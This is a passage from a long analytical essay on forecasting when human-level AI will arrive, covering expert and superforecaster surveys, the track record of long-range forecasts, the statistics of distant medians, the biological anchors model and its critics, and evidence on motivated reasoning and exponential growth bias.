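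Unlike most surveys, the panel makes some forecasts that can be checked soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Naam puts that model's horizon at about four hours, which would mean it exceeded both year-end forecasts within three weeks of the survey's opening.

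The same experts thought an eight-hour horizon by 2030 was as likely as not. Four hours is one doubling short of that, so even at METR's slower long-run pace of a doubling every seven months, a model would reach eight hours around the end of 2026. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same tendency. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as events they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, says his own forecasts were also too slow.

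This is good evidence that people underestimated progress on measured tasks in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster who underestimated how fast test scores would rise may still be right that the tests leave out something difficult. Simon made the opposite mistake when he treated a program that played good chess as a sign that general intelligence was close. Still, people who were surprised by recent progress should have less confidence in the judgement that led them to expect less, and many of them rely on that same judgement when they predict a distant date for human-level AI.

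### How accuracy changes with distance

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser went on to review long-range forecasting in general, looking at past attempts to predict events at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Most forecasters had been too vague for anyone to judge whether they were right. They seldom said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple rule, such as "nothing will change", to compare their forecasts with. Hardly anyone has made long-range forecasts in a form that others can test, so the research doesn't show that such forecasts are worthless.

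One of the better tests of long-range technology forecasts uses a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with technical backgrounds judge the list. They found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Computing hardware was improving along a steady trend, so forecasters could work out roughly what would become possible. This supports extending measured trends in AI for a few decades, as long as human-level AI depends on things that those trends measure. The low overall rate also counts against assuming that technology usually arrives sooner than forecasters expect.

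The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the most thorough record of expert forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that in his earlier research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance as their forecasts approached about five years ahead. He knew of no evidence that anyone could make more than obvious predictions about such events ten years ahead.

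In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following five, ten and 25 years. The forecasts were about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would move, both of which change slowly. Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expert knowledge can therefore be useful over decades, at least where change is rare and the past contains similar cases. Human-level AI has no precedent, and the money and computing power used to develop AI have been changing very quickly.

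The longest of those forecasts covered 25 years. Brooks's dates of 2200 and 2300 are about seven and eleven times as far away. To test whether anyone can predict technology over two centuries, researchers would need a large set of precise forecasts from the 1820s with probabilities attached, and no such set exists.

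## What evidence a confident date needs

Nobody has a record of forecasting technology two centuries ahead, so anyone confident of a date that distant needs some other reason for confidence. Many people don't notice this. In *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), Muehlhauser described conversations with leading scientists who agreed with him that the future is very hard to predict, then told him that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. That is a demanding prediction, because it requires everyone who works on the problem to fail for half a century.

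In his post, Muehlhauser first accused the scientists of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could know this without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Another reader replied that he couldn't, but that nobody can consistently claim to know little about the future and also "set strong lower bounds on technology development times". Muehlhauser withdrew the accusation but kept the point about consistency, quoting a line that matches this reply. That point doesn't show that distant dates are usually wrong.

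He also suggested that scientists miss the contradiction because doubting that AI will arrive soon and announcing that it won't both feel like scientific caution, even though the announcement is a prediction. People who can't see how to solve a problem may also mistake their ignorance for knowledge that the problem is very hard. Muehlhauser thinks Wilbur Wright did this when he despaired of flight in 1901.

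### Why a breakthrough can look distant until it happens

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people who say AGI is fifty years away usually mean that they don't see how to build it. Not seeing how feels the same to a researcher two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. Breakthroughs happen when the best-informed people know enough, but most experts judge by their own knowledge and by current tools. Yudkowsky estimated that, with the tools of 2017, one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

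Yudkowsky concluded that AGI will have no fire alarm, meaning no sign of its approach that everyone accepts. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that after an alarm everyone knows they can leave without looking foolish. He expected every sign of AGI to be like the smoke, because people could always argue about what it meant. This fits 2026 fairly well, since four scholars have announced in *Nature* that AGI exists while others expect it to take decades.

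A reader of the essay rightly objected that a breakthrough that looked distant shortly before it happened doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. But that person must still give the next roll a 5% chance of success, so it is a mistake to treat a long expected wait as a guarantee that nothing will happen soon.

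Yudkowsky also described a way to test confident pessimists. At a conference, he heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50–60%, and one reached about 70% within a few months.

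Yudkowsky inferred that the panel had no real model of future progress. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that AGI was near. Someone can be sure that no person will run 100 metres in five seconds this century and still be unable to predict next year's best time. That confidence is based on what we know about human bodies, though, and the panel offered nothing comparable about AI.

### Whether a distant median can be humble

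In a 2022 online debate, one writer put the chance of AGI arriving within 50 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it taking over 500 years at more than 25%. The writer defined AGI as software that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. A critic asked whether the forecast showed enough humility. The writer replied that humility means having a wide distribution, and that centring it hundreds of years away was a separate matter. The critic answered that a distant median implies near-certainty that AGI isn't coming soon, and called that ridiculously overconfident.

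Suppose the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The wait is then as likely to be less than a tenth of the median as more than ten times the median. Sigma measures the distribution's spread. About two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median if sigma is 1, and within a factor of 7.4 if sigma is 2.

The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/*M*) / sigma), where *M* is the median and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the median is 200 years and *t* is 20, ln(*t*/*M*) is −2.30. The chance of arrival within 20 years is then Φ(−2.30), or about 1%, if sigma is 1, and Φ(−1.15), or about 12%, if sigma is 2.

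| Spread (sigma) around a median of 200 years | 80% interval | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 to 380 years | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 | 56 to 720 years | 1% |
| 1.45 | 31 to 1,280 years | 6% |
| 2 | 15 to 2,600 years | 12% |
| 3 | 4 to 9,400 years | 22% |

So the critic was wrong in general, because a distant median can leave a substantial chance of early arrival, but right about this writer. If we take the stated limits of 10% and 25% as exact, they fit a distribution with a median of about 226 years and a sigma of about 1.2. That distribution is wide in years, but it gives AGI only a 2% chance of arriving within 20 years.

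The combined forecast of AI researchers in 2023 suggests what a typical spread looks like. Its 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2027, 2047 and 2186 fit a sigma of roughly 1.45. Someone who kept this spread but moved the median to 200 years would give human-level AI about a 6% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, close to the 7% that a constant arrival rate implies.

The writer was also right that humility applies to forecasts with a near median, which can be too confident that AGI won't come late. In a lognormal forecast with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, the chance of waiting more than a century is about 1%.

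Most people's ranges are too narrow at both ends. Muehlhauser quotes research in which people's 80% confidence ranges contained the true answer only 30–40% of the time. If a forecaster with a sigma of 1 is equally overconfident, and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, sigma should be about 2.8. With a median of 200 years, the chance of arrival within 20 years then rises from 1% to about 21%. With a median of 10 years, the chance of waiting more than a century rises by the same amount. This is only a rough guide, since the research was not about technologies centuries ahead.

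Humility about when AGI will arrive isn't enough to determine a probability distribution. As one participant in the debate pointed out, nobody can spread probability evenly over an infinite future. Someone who spreads it evenly over the next 10,000 years gives AGI a 0.2% chance of arriving within 20 years. Someone who gives equal probability to arrival in 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 years, and spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, gets about 33%. Both could claim to know nothing, so choosing between their distributions requires some knowledge of AI.

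### The case for a low starting probability

People who expect a long wait can argue that near and distant dates need not meet the same standard of evidence. Flying cars, fusion power plants, cities on the Moon and cures for ageing have been imagined for generations, and in any decade nearly all such technologies fail to arrive. Suppose 2% of them arrive each decade. Someone who knows nothing else about a technology should then give it a 2% chance of arriving in the next decade and about a 4% chance in the next 20 years. They can be about 96% sure that it won't arrive within 20 years without knowing of any obstacle.

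This is a serious reply to Muehlhauser. It shows that someone who knows little about a technology can still set a fairly strong lower bound on when it will arrive, because the base rate applies even when the details are unknown. A claim that AGI will come in the 2030s picks out one decade from many, so it needs more evidence than a claim that it won't. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, partly agrees. He thinks anyone who claims to predict something new about the distant future should face a lot of initial scepticism, and that people can sometimes predict that a technology will come, but almost never when.

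The 2% figure depends on the reference class, which includes everything from teleportation to better batteries. AI also belongs to narrower classes, such as computing technologies, which arrived on time far more often than other innovations on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list. The critic in the 2022 debate made this point by asking whether the writer would also give hundred-year medians to self-driving cars and to programs that generate five-minute videos. The writer said no, because partial versions of those technologies already worked and engineers could see how to improve them. The writer argued that AGI had no such partial version, since no program had the general intelligence of a toddler, a cat or even a bee.

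Both sides can use this as a test. The writer's evidence included things GPT-3 could not do, such as spend more computation on harder questions, use outside tools or remember anything beyond its prompt. The writer also said no such model could run code, get an error, look it up and fix the code. Coding agents now do this routinely, and models can reason at length before answering a hard question, but lasting memory is still a weakness. By the writer's own standard, AGI is now more like self-driving cars were in 2022, although someone can still doubt that a good coding agent is a partial version of a general mind.

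A reader of Muehlhauser's post proposed a similar test from mathematics. A problem is probably far from a solution if even the easier problems around it look out of reach. The Riemann hypothesis, for instance, implies a weaker statement called the Lindelöf hypothesis, and nobody has proved that either. The reader wasn't sure how to apply this to AI. The test gives mixed results in 2026, because AI has solved many hard problems with checkable answers but still does badly at judgement and at learning on the job.

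Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence it takes to raise a low starting probability. Raising a 4% chance of AGI within 20 years to 10% takes evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely if AGI is coming in that time as if it isn't. Raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely. Much weaker evidence is therefore enough to make near-certain dismissal of an early date unreasonable than to make that date the best guess.

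Strong pessimism is sometimes justified. Another of Muehlhauser's readers gave two examples, squaring the circle and travelling near the speed of light. Mathematicians have proved the first impossible. Engineers can rule out the second for the near future because they know roughly how much energy it would take, and no practical engine comes close to supplying it. To rule out human-level AI in the same way, a forecaster would have to know what it requires and how quickly researchers are progressing toward it.

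### Anchoring a forecast in biology

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate both in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Her method, called biological anchors, has four steps:

1. Use the brain, a human lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution to estimate how much computation AGI might need.
2. Put a weight on each of these anchors, because nobody knows which is right.
3. Project how quickly computing will get cheaper, how much companies will spend on it and how quickly algorithms will become more efficient.
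4. Find when the available computation will reach each estimate, and combine the results into a distribution over dates.

Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI was around 2050. Yudkowsky replied with a long dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of several forecasters. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and that people can graph only the first. He thinks matching the brain's computation is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than matching its power use of about 20 watts, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently.

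He also tested the report's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. He estimated that this implied a gain of only about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because some of the old methods stopped improving no matter how much computation researchers gave them.

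Yudkowsky's main historical example is weaker. He says the roboticist Moravec predicted strong AI by about 2010 because he expected supercomputers to match the brain by then. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this was uncharitable. He found a passage in which Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer would have it by 2030. Christiano read Moravec as expecting large effects from AI at some point between those dates, so the prediction had not failed by 2021.

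Yudkowsky also objects that forecasters keep putting AI about thirty years away, a pattern he calls Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's median fits it exactly. But the twenty-sided die shows why this isn't necessarily a mistake. If the arrival rate were constant and the median wait were thirty years, "thirty years" would be the right answer every year until AI arrived, and there would be a 25% chance that it still wouldn't have arrived after sixty years. The pattern is a good reason to ask what a forecast depends on, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

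In the comments, Carl Shulman defended the focus on computing power, arguing that it was the biggest source of change because it had grown by many factors of ten, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. Experiments with chess programs that Christiano reported partly support him. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's computing costs far more, by well over a thousandfold. But the older program couldn't reach the standard of 2015 even with vastly more hardware, so reaching that standard also required better methods. Human-level AI would be a new standard too, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour.

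### How one number moved the date

By February 2026, enough data existed to check the report's assumptions. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the writer Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's estimates put the actual gain at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, the report predicted that effective computation, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

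Alexander says the forecast covered a gap of about twelve factors of ten. Crossing it takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years if it is 10.7-fold, but would take about 150 years if growth were only 20% a year. This calculation assumes a constant growth rate, but it shows how much one input can move the date, and that a similar model could produce a very long timeline.

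Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered it because she thought progress on a broader task would be slower. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Her range of dates was wide, but it still gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who attributes this to the model treating important rates as single known values instead of giving them ranges.

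Other critics thought Cotra's date was too early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that hardware would improve more slowly than she assumed, which would make the forecast later and more uncertain. Her estimates of hardware prices have held up so far. Someone who knew in 2020 only that the report was uncertain could not have told whether its date should be earlier or later.

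Alexander thinks the bio anchors method still works, because correcting a few inputs gives a date near 2030, and because progress has mostly come from more effective computation and not from a new kind of AI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes both points. Rough estimates work well when each input is off by no more than about a factor of two. Five such errors, some too high and some too low, typically combine to less than a factor of five. But one completely wrong input ruins the answer, however carefully the forecaster averages it with others. For instance, the computation in Cotra's evolutionary anchor comes overwhelmingly from nematode worms, which the post describes as irrelevant to how human intelligence evolved.

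The same post argues that AI progress sped up partly because developers found that models do better when they use more computation while answering. Yudkowsky had expected new methods to overturn such forecasts. But he had also suspected that making GPT-style models larger would bring little improvement beyond roughly GPT-4's level. Models have since improved well past that level, but developers changed the training as well as the size, so this isn't a clean test of his suspicion.

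It is premature to declare Yudkowsky the winner, as the post does. He thought Cotra's dates were too late, and the measured trends since then support him. But most definitions of AGI remain unmet, and if it arrives in 2050, her median will have been right. His reasons for distrusting her date also apply to his own suspicion that AGI will come sooner, and to anyone's certainty that it will take centuries.

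### What to ask of a forecaster

Someone who offers a confident date, whether five years away or three hundred, should be able to provide the following:

- A mechanism that explains the date. For a distant date, this means a specific obstacle and a reason why it will take so long to overcome. For a near date, it means a reason why the current trend will continue and why it leads to human-level AI. Not being able to imagine the solution is not a mechanism, and neither is a line on a graph.
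- A rate measured on relevant data. Cotra's figure for algorithms came from real measurements, but they were of image recognition, where researchers had already found many of the easy gains. Someone who predicts centuries from slow progress in robotics has to show that human-level AI depends on robotics.
- A stated distribution. A person whose median is 2226 should also give the chance of arrival by 2046, and a person whose median is 2030 should give the chance of waiting until 2130. It helps to estimate the early and late ends separately. In one study that Muehlhauser cites, this raised the share of 80% ranges containing the true answer to nearly 60%. The distribution should also allow for errors in the rates behind it.
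- Earlier checkpoints. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a good example because it gives a date and reasons that people can check before then. One reason is that leading models did badly on the first two ARC tests, which people find easy. Models have since nearly mastered the first test, so that reason is now weaker, although the prediction itself may still come true.
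- A record of being right, which has to include predictions that something won't happen. Muehlhauser recommends writing these down with probabilities and checking them later. He admitted that he knew of no study showing that practice on short-range predictions improves long-range ones, but short-range predictions do reveal errors quickly. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 how AI would progress that year. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Yudkowsky's record includes a 1999 estimate that AI would begin improving itself beyond human level in 2020.

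## Motives and feelings behind the dates people give

People on both sides of the argument over AI accuse forecasters of choosing dates that suit them, and a forecaster can face this accusation even after giving reasons, probabilities and a track record. The best-known version is that futurists expect the technology they hope for to arrive just in time to save them.

### The Maes–Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn 70. Brooks later wrote that the two dates matched in every case. Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data.

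Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, made this a general rule in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. Under the Maes–Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. The law is also named after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly also gathered predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI changes the world beyond imagining. About half the predictors would be alive to see the Singularity on their predicted date if they lived to 100, a much weaker pattern than Maes reported.

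Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on AI predictions. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in 12 of these (22%) the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly across the 60 years around each person's expected death, about nine would have fallen that close by chance, so the result is weak support for the law at best.

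AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on a later version of the same data. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, a 70-year-old should predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old, so age and predicted wait should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Neither test rules out the possibility that a minority of people follow the law. Suppose a quarter of predictors choose the year of their expected death and the rest choose dates unrelated to their age. If the standard deviation is 12 years for ages and 30 years for predicted waits, the correlation between age and predicted wait is about −0.25 × 12/30, or −0.1. In a sample of 55, chance alone often produces a correlation that large.

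The tests can also miss hopes unrelated to the predictor's death. A hopeful 30-year-old has no reason to want AI to arrive when she is 80 rather than 50. Kelly's wording of the law covers her too, because it only requires the date to fall within her lifetime. By that wording, however, a prediction of "twenty years" from almost anyone under 60 fits the law, whether it comes from hope, habit or good evidence. Kurzweil's date of 2029, when he will be 81, also fits. But he had already named that year in 1999, when he was 51, so he hasn't been postponing it as he has aged.

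AI Impacts suggests that the law may work better for mind uploading or the Singularity than for human-level AI, because those might directly save someone from dying. It also proposes testing for wishful thinking more broadly by checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

Kelly suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so the futures they picture in detail fall within their lifetimes. This explanation doesn't depend on wishful thinking.

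### Alleged motives for early dates

Brooks thinks people want to live at a special time. A reader commenting on his 2026 essay about how slowly technologies spread asked whether the process was getting faster. Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking "this time is different". He compared this to expecting to be alive when Jesus returns, and attributed it to a wish to be "amongst the chosen". He also took the comment as proof that he was right about this wish. But whether technologies now spread faster is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on the reader's feelings.

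Other critics emphasise money. A 2019 online essay argued that AI projects attract more funding if their leaders say success is near. It gave the example of Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years and later won very large European funding for the Human Brain Project. No such simulation existed in 2019. The essay also described how governments can fund AI for fear that a rival will get it first, as happened after Japan's 1982 launch of its Fifth Generation computer project, which largely failed.

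Several people replied that the essay looked at only one side. One agreed that business executives were probably too optimistic, but noted that many people who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits. Another said that non-profits and universities also benefit from alarm, because a dangerous new technology creates demand for their advice. Six years later, one participant admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. They wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it.

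Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a distant, vaguely defined future. He argues that because nobody can check these promises now, they can attract investment for longer than ordinary hype. If he is right, a company can attract investors without promising AGI next year, as long as its date is close enough to excite them and too vague to clearly fail. Researchers may have a similar incentive. Armstrong and Sotala mention the theory that people like to predict AI in 15 to 25 years because this makes their work seem important, while nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. Both are theories about why people might exaggerate, without measurements of how much anyone's forecast has changed.

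Fear could also lead people to predict earlier dates. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, describes how frightened people might gather, confirm each other's fears and become more frightened. The writer's father had a simpler theory, that people who can't face their own death project it onto the world and see catastrophe everywhere. The writer accepts that AI may pose a real danger and isn't sure that either theory is correct.

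Fear of death appears in two opposite explanations for early dates. In Kelly's, people who fear death expect AI soon because it might save them, and in the father's, because it might kill them. Since fear of death can explain an early date from almost anyone, whether hopeful or afraid, the fit is poor evidence that the explanation is true.

Some apparent bias comes from planning. A safety researcher may prepare for AI in 2030 because there would be little time to act if it came then, even if she thinks it will probably come later. If her colleagues mistake 2030 for her forecast, her timeline will sound shorter than it is. One person who replied to the 2019 essay warned that forecasters should estimate the probabilities before deciding which cases matter most.

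### Alleged motives for distant dates

AI researchers have a professional reason to avoid early dates. Funding and interest have collapsed several times, in periods known as AI winters, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. According to one reply to the 2019 essay, this history led many researchers to see distant dates as more scientific and to worry that another burst of hype would damage the field's credibility. Researchers who predict 2200 will not live to see whether they were right, so they avoid the embarrassment that a failed early prediction may bring within ten years.

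A distant date can also be convenient. Another reply pointed out that a researcher who says AGI is far away, but that today's more limited AI will be very important, gets most of the benefits of enthusiasm. The work still sounds valuable, and nobody has to think about what happens if machines overtake people. The same message can comfort readers who find that prospect frightening.

A third possible influence on the dates is abstract thinking, which involves no self-interest. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman found that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, and that things they think of abstractly also seem further away. Hanson uses the first finding to argue that researchers' dates for human-level AI are unreliable. The second suggests that the dates may be too late, because "human-level AI" is a very abstract phrase and might feel remote even if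 the machine were nearly finished. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments were not about AI.

People who give distant dates can also have a reputation to defend. Brooks publicly reviews his cautious 2018 predictions every year, so the early arrival of human-level AI would embarrass him. Other people give dates that go against their apparent interests. Erdil's opinion deserves a little more trust because he became a leading advocate of longer timelines despite co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

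### Who ends up being counted

A selection effect can make a group of forecasters lean towards early dates even if none of them is biased. People who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it, and people who work on it are more likely to publish a date or answer a survey.

An example shows how strong it can be. Suppose a large population of students make honest guesses about how long human-level AI will take. Their median guess is 50 years, and the logarithms of their guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only the fifth of students with the shortest guesses go into AI, the typical guess inside the field will be the tenth percentile of the whole population:

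50 × e^−1.28 ≈ 14 years

In this example, a survey of the field would give a median of 14 years and a survey of the whole population would give 50, even though nobody has changed their mind or let a wish affect their judgement.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found large gaps between the dates given by people in different occupations. It took published predictions made since 2000, grouped them by the predictor's occupation, and recorded the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

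| Group | Median predicted year |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |
| All groups together | 2042 |

The people working on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, and 68 years sooner than people outside both groups. People made these predictions over a period of at least 12 years, so some of the differences may reflect when each prediction was made.

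Surveys show smaller gaps. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date from people at AGI conferences was only eight to ten years earlier than the medians from the other groups. AI Impacts notes that computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers in a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One likely reason is that surveys reach people who would never have published a date. A philosopher with no strong view on AI has little reason to write about when it will arrive, while one who thinks it nearly impossible may write a book. Selection can therefore make outsiders' published dates later and insiders' earlier.

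The gaps could also exist because insiders know more. AI Impacts says its comparison can't separate the two explanations, but short-range forecasts can help. If selection alone made insiders optimistic, they should overestimate progress over the next year or two. When Todd scored recent forecasts, AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public. This suggests insiders had useful knowledge, at least about the near future.

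*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a sceptical blog post, applied the selection argument to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It argued that people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to spend years studying it, so the movement's AGI experts were largely self-selected. The same is true of people who have spent years arguing that AGI is far away.

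### Experiments on wishful forecasting

Wishes do affect forecasts in other subjects. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) asked 900 people who they wanted to win the 2016 American presidential election and who they thought would win, then showed them evidence and asked for a new forecast. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected.

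People can also mislead themselves through their choice of sources. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* describes an experiment in which participants played lotteries and chose "psychics" to predict the results. Those who preferred psychics who often predicted wins saw more good news and came to believe they had won more often. For each standard deviation of extra good news, their estimate of their own wins rose by about 0.23 standard deviations. Someone who reads only the AI forecasters they find reassuring, or only the ones they find exciting, could go wrong in the same way.

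Experts show a similar pattern, though its cause is less clear. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, a study of future office work, experts rated how desirable and how likely various changes were. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.33 for the present and 0.43 for the future, so desirability accounts for about 18% of the variation in how likely the future changes seemed. The experts may have expected what they wanted. They may also have reasoned, sensibly, that people work to bring about changes they like.

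The most relevant experiments are about AI itself. Meikle's doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), reports six online studies with American participants. Three of them tested whether people resist unwelcome conclusions about AI. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
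| 802 | In 50 years computers will have a certain level of intelligence compared with chimpanzees | 4.54 |
| | The same, compared with humans | 4.29 |
| 639 | Predictions about advanced technology, such as machines that can do most human tasks by 2060 | 4.16 |
| | The same, with a pleasant consequence such as more freedom | 4.15 |
| | The same, with an unpleasant consequence such as mass unemployment | 3.66 |
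| 909 | Machines will help people do nearly all jobs, bringing prosperity | 4.09 |
| | Machines will replace people in nearly all jobs, bringing poverty | 3.48 |

In the first of these studies, participants chose how intelligent computers were and how quickly they were improving. Meikle then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years ahead. Some participants were reluctant to accept a conclusion about humans that followed from their own assumptions. The difference was very small overall, but it was 0.58 points among those who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year.

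The effect in the second study was 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who read the plain statements would agree more strongly than a random person who read the unpleasant ones about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect in the third study was slightly smaller, at 0.34. Meikle and Bonner later published the research as *Unaware and Unaccepting* in the peer-reviewed journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. In the University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle summed up the result as "We’re motivated to believe things we want to have happen".

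That conclusion is plausible, but the studies don't fully separate what people want from what they find believable. The statement about unemployment says both that machines will be able to do the work and that this will put people out of jobs. Someone can doubt the second claim for reasons unrelated to what they want. It is also easier to believe that computers will far surpass chimpanzees than that they will far surpass people. Even if motives explain the whole effect, half a point on a seven-point scale is far too small to explain why one person says 2030 and another says 2300.

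### Underestimating exponential growth

People can also misjudge dates through an arithmetic error called exponential growth bias. They tend to underestimate growth that keeps multiplying, usually because they imagine that it adds about the same amount each time.

Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, how much $1 would grow to at various interest rates. At 50% a year for 20 years, about 98% guessed too low. The correct answer is about $3,325, and a typical guess was around $40.

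People also underestimate exponential growth when they judge how a disease will spread. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many cases there would be if an infection grew by 26% a day. Ninety per cent showed this bias, and the median guess was 15,000 cases when the true answer was about one million. When the researchers described almost the same growth as doubling every three days, 67% showed the bias and the median guess rose to 256,000.

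Even people with advanced training in mathematics underestimate exponential growth, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most participants knew that other people underestimate such growth, but then underestimated it themselves. But in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, the bias shrank when participants read a three-sentence warning or worked out the answer in four intermediate steps.

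This bias could make AI seem much further away than it is. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will be 4,096 times as long after four years. Someone who assumes every four months will add as much as the first four did will expect it to be only 13 times as long.

But the experiments can't show that AI will keep growing like this. Participants knew the growth rate because the researchers told them, but nobody can tell an AI forecaster how long the present rate will last. Someone who has learned to distrust linear forecasts may make the opposite mistake and keep predicting exponential growth long after growth has levelled off.

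Meikle's own results also raise doubts about how much the bias affects AI dates. He predicted that ordinary people would expect slower progress than experts, but they expected it to be faster. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The public's median date for a 50% chance of a computer passing it was 2030, while experts at a 2009 conference had said 2040. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the public said 2055, compared with 2075 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The experts had answered several years earlier, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't suggest that the public's dates were too late.

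In another of Meikle's studies, 213 people estimated when AI would do things it had already done. AI had beaten a professional poker player earlier that year, yet the median estimate for this was 2020, and 7% said it would never happen. He took this as evidence that people underestimate fast growth, but it may only show that they hadn't heard about the result.

### What a charge of bias can show

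An accusation of bias matters most when people have only an expert's word to go on. Suppose an expert says AI is coming soon, and would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. A listener who had thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 75% likely. But if the expert's salary depends on optimism, so that they would say it 80% of the time even if it weren't true, the listener should move only to about 53%.

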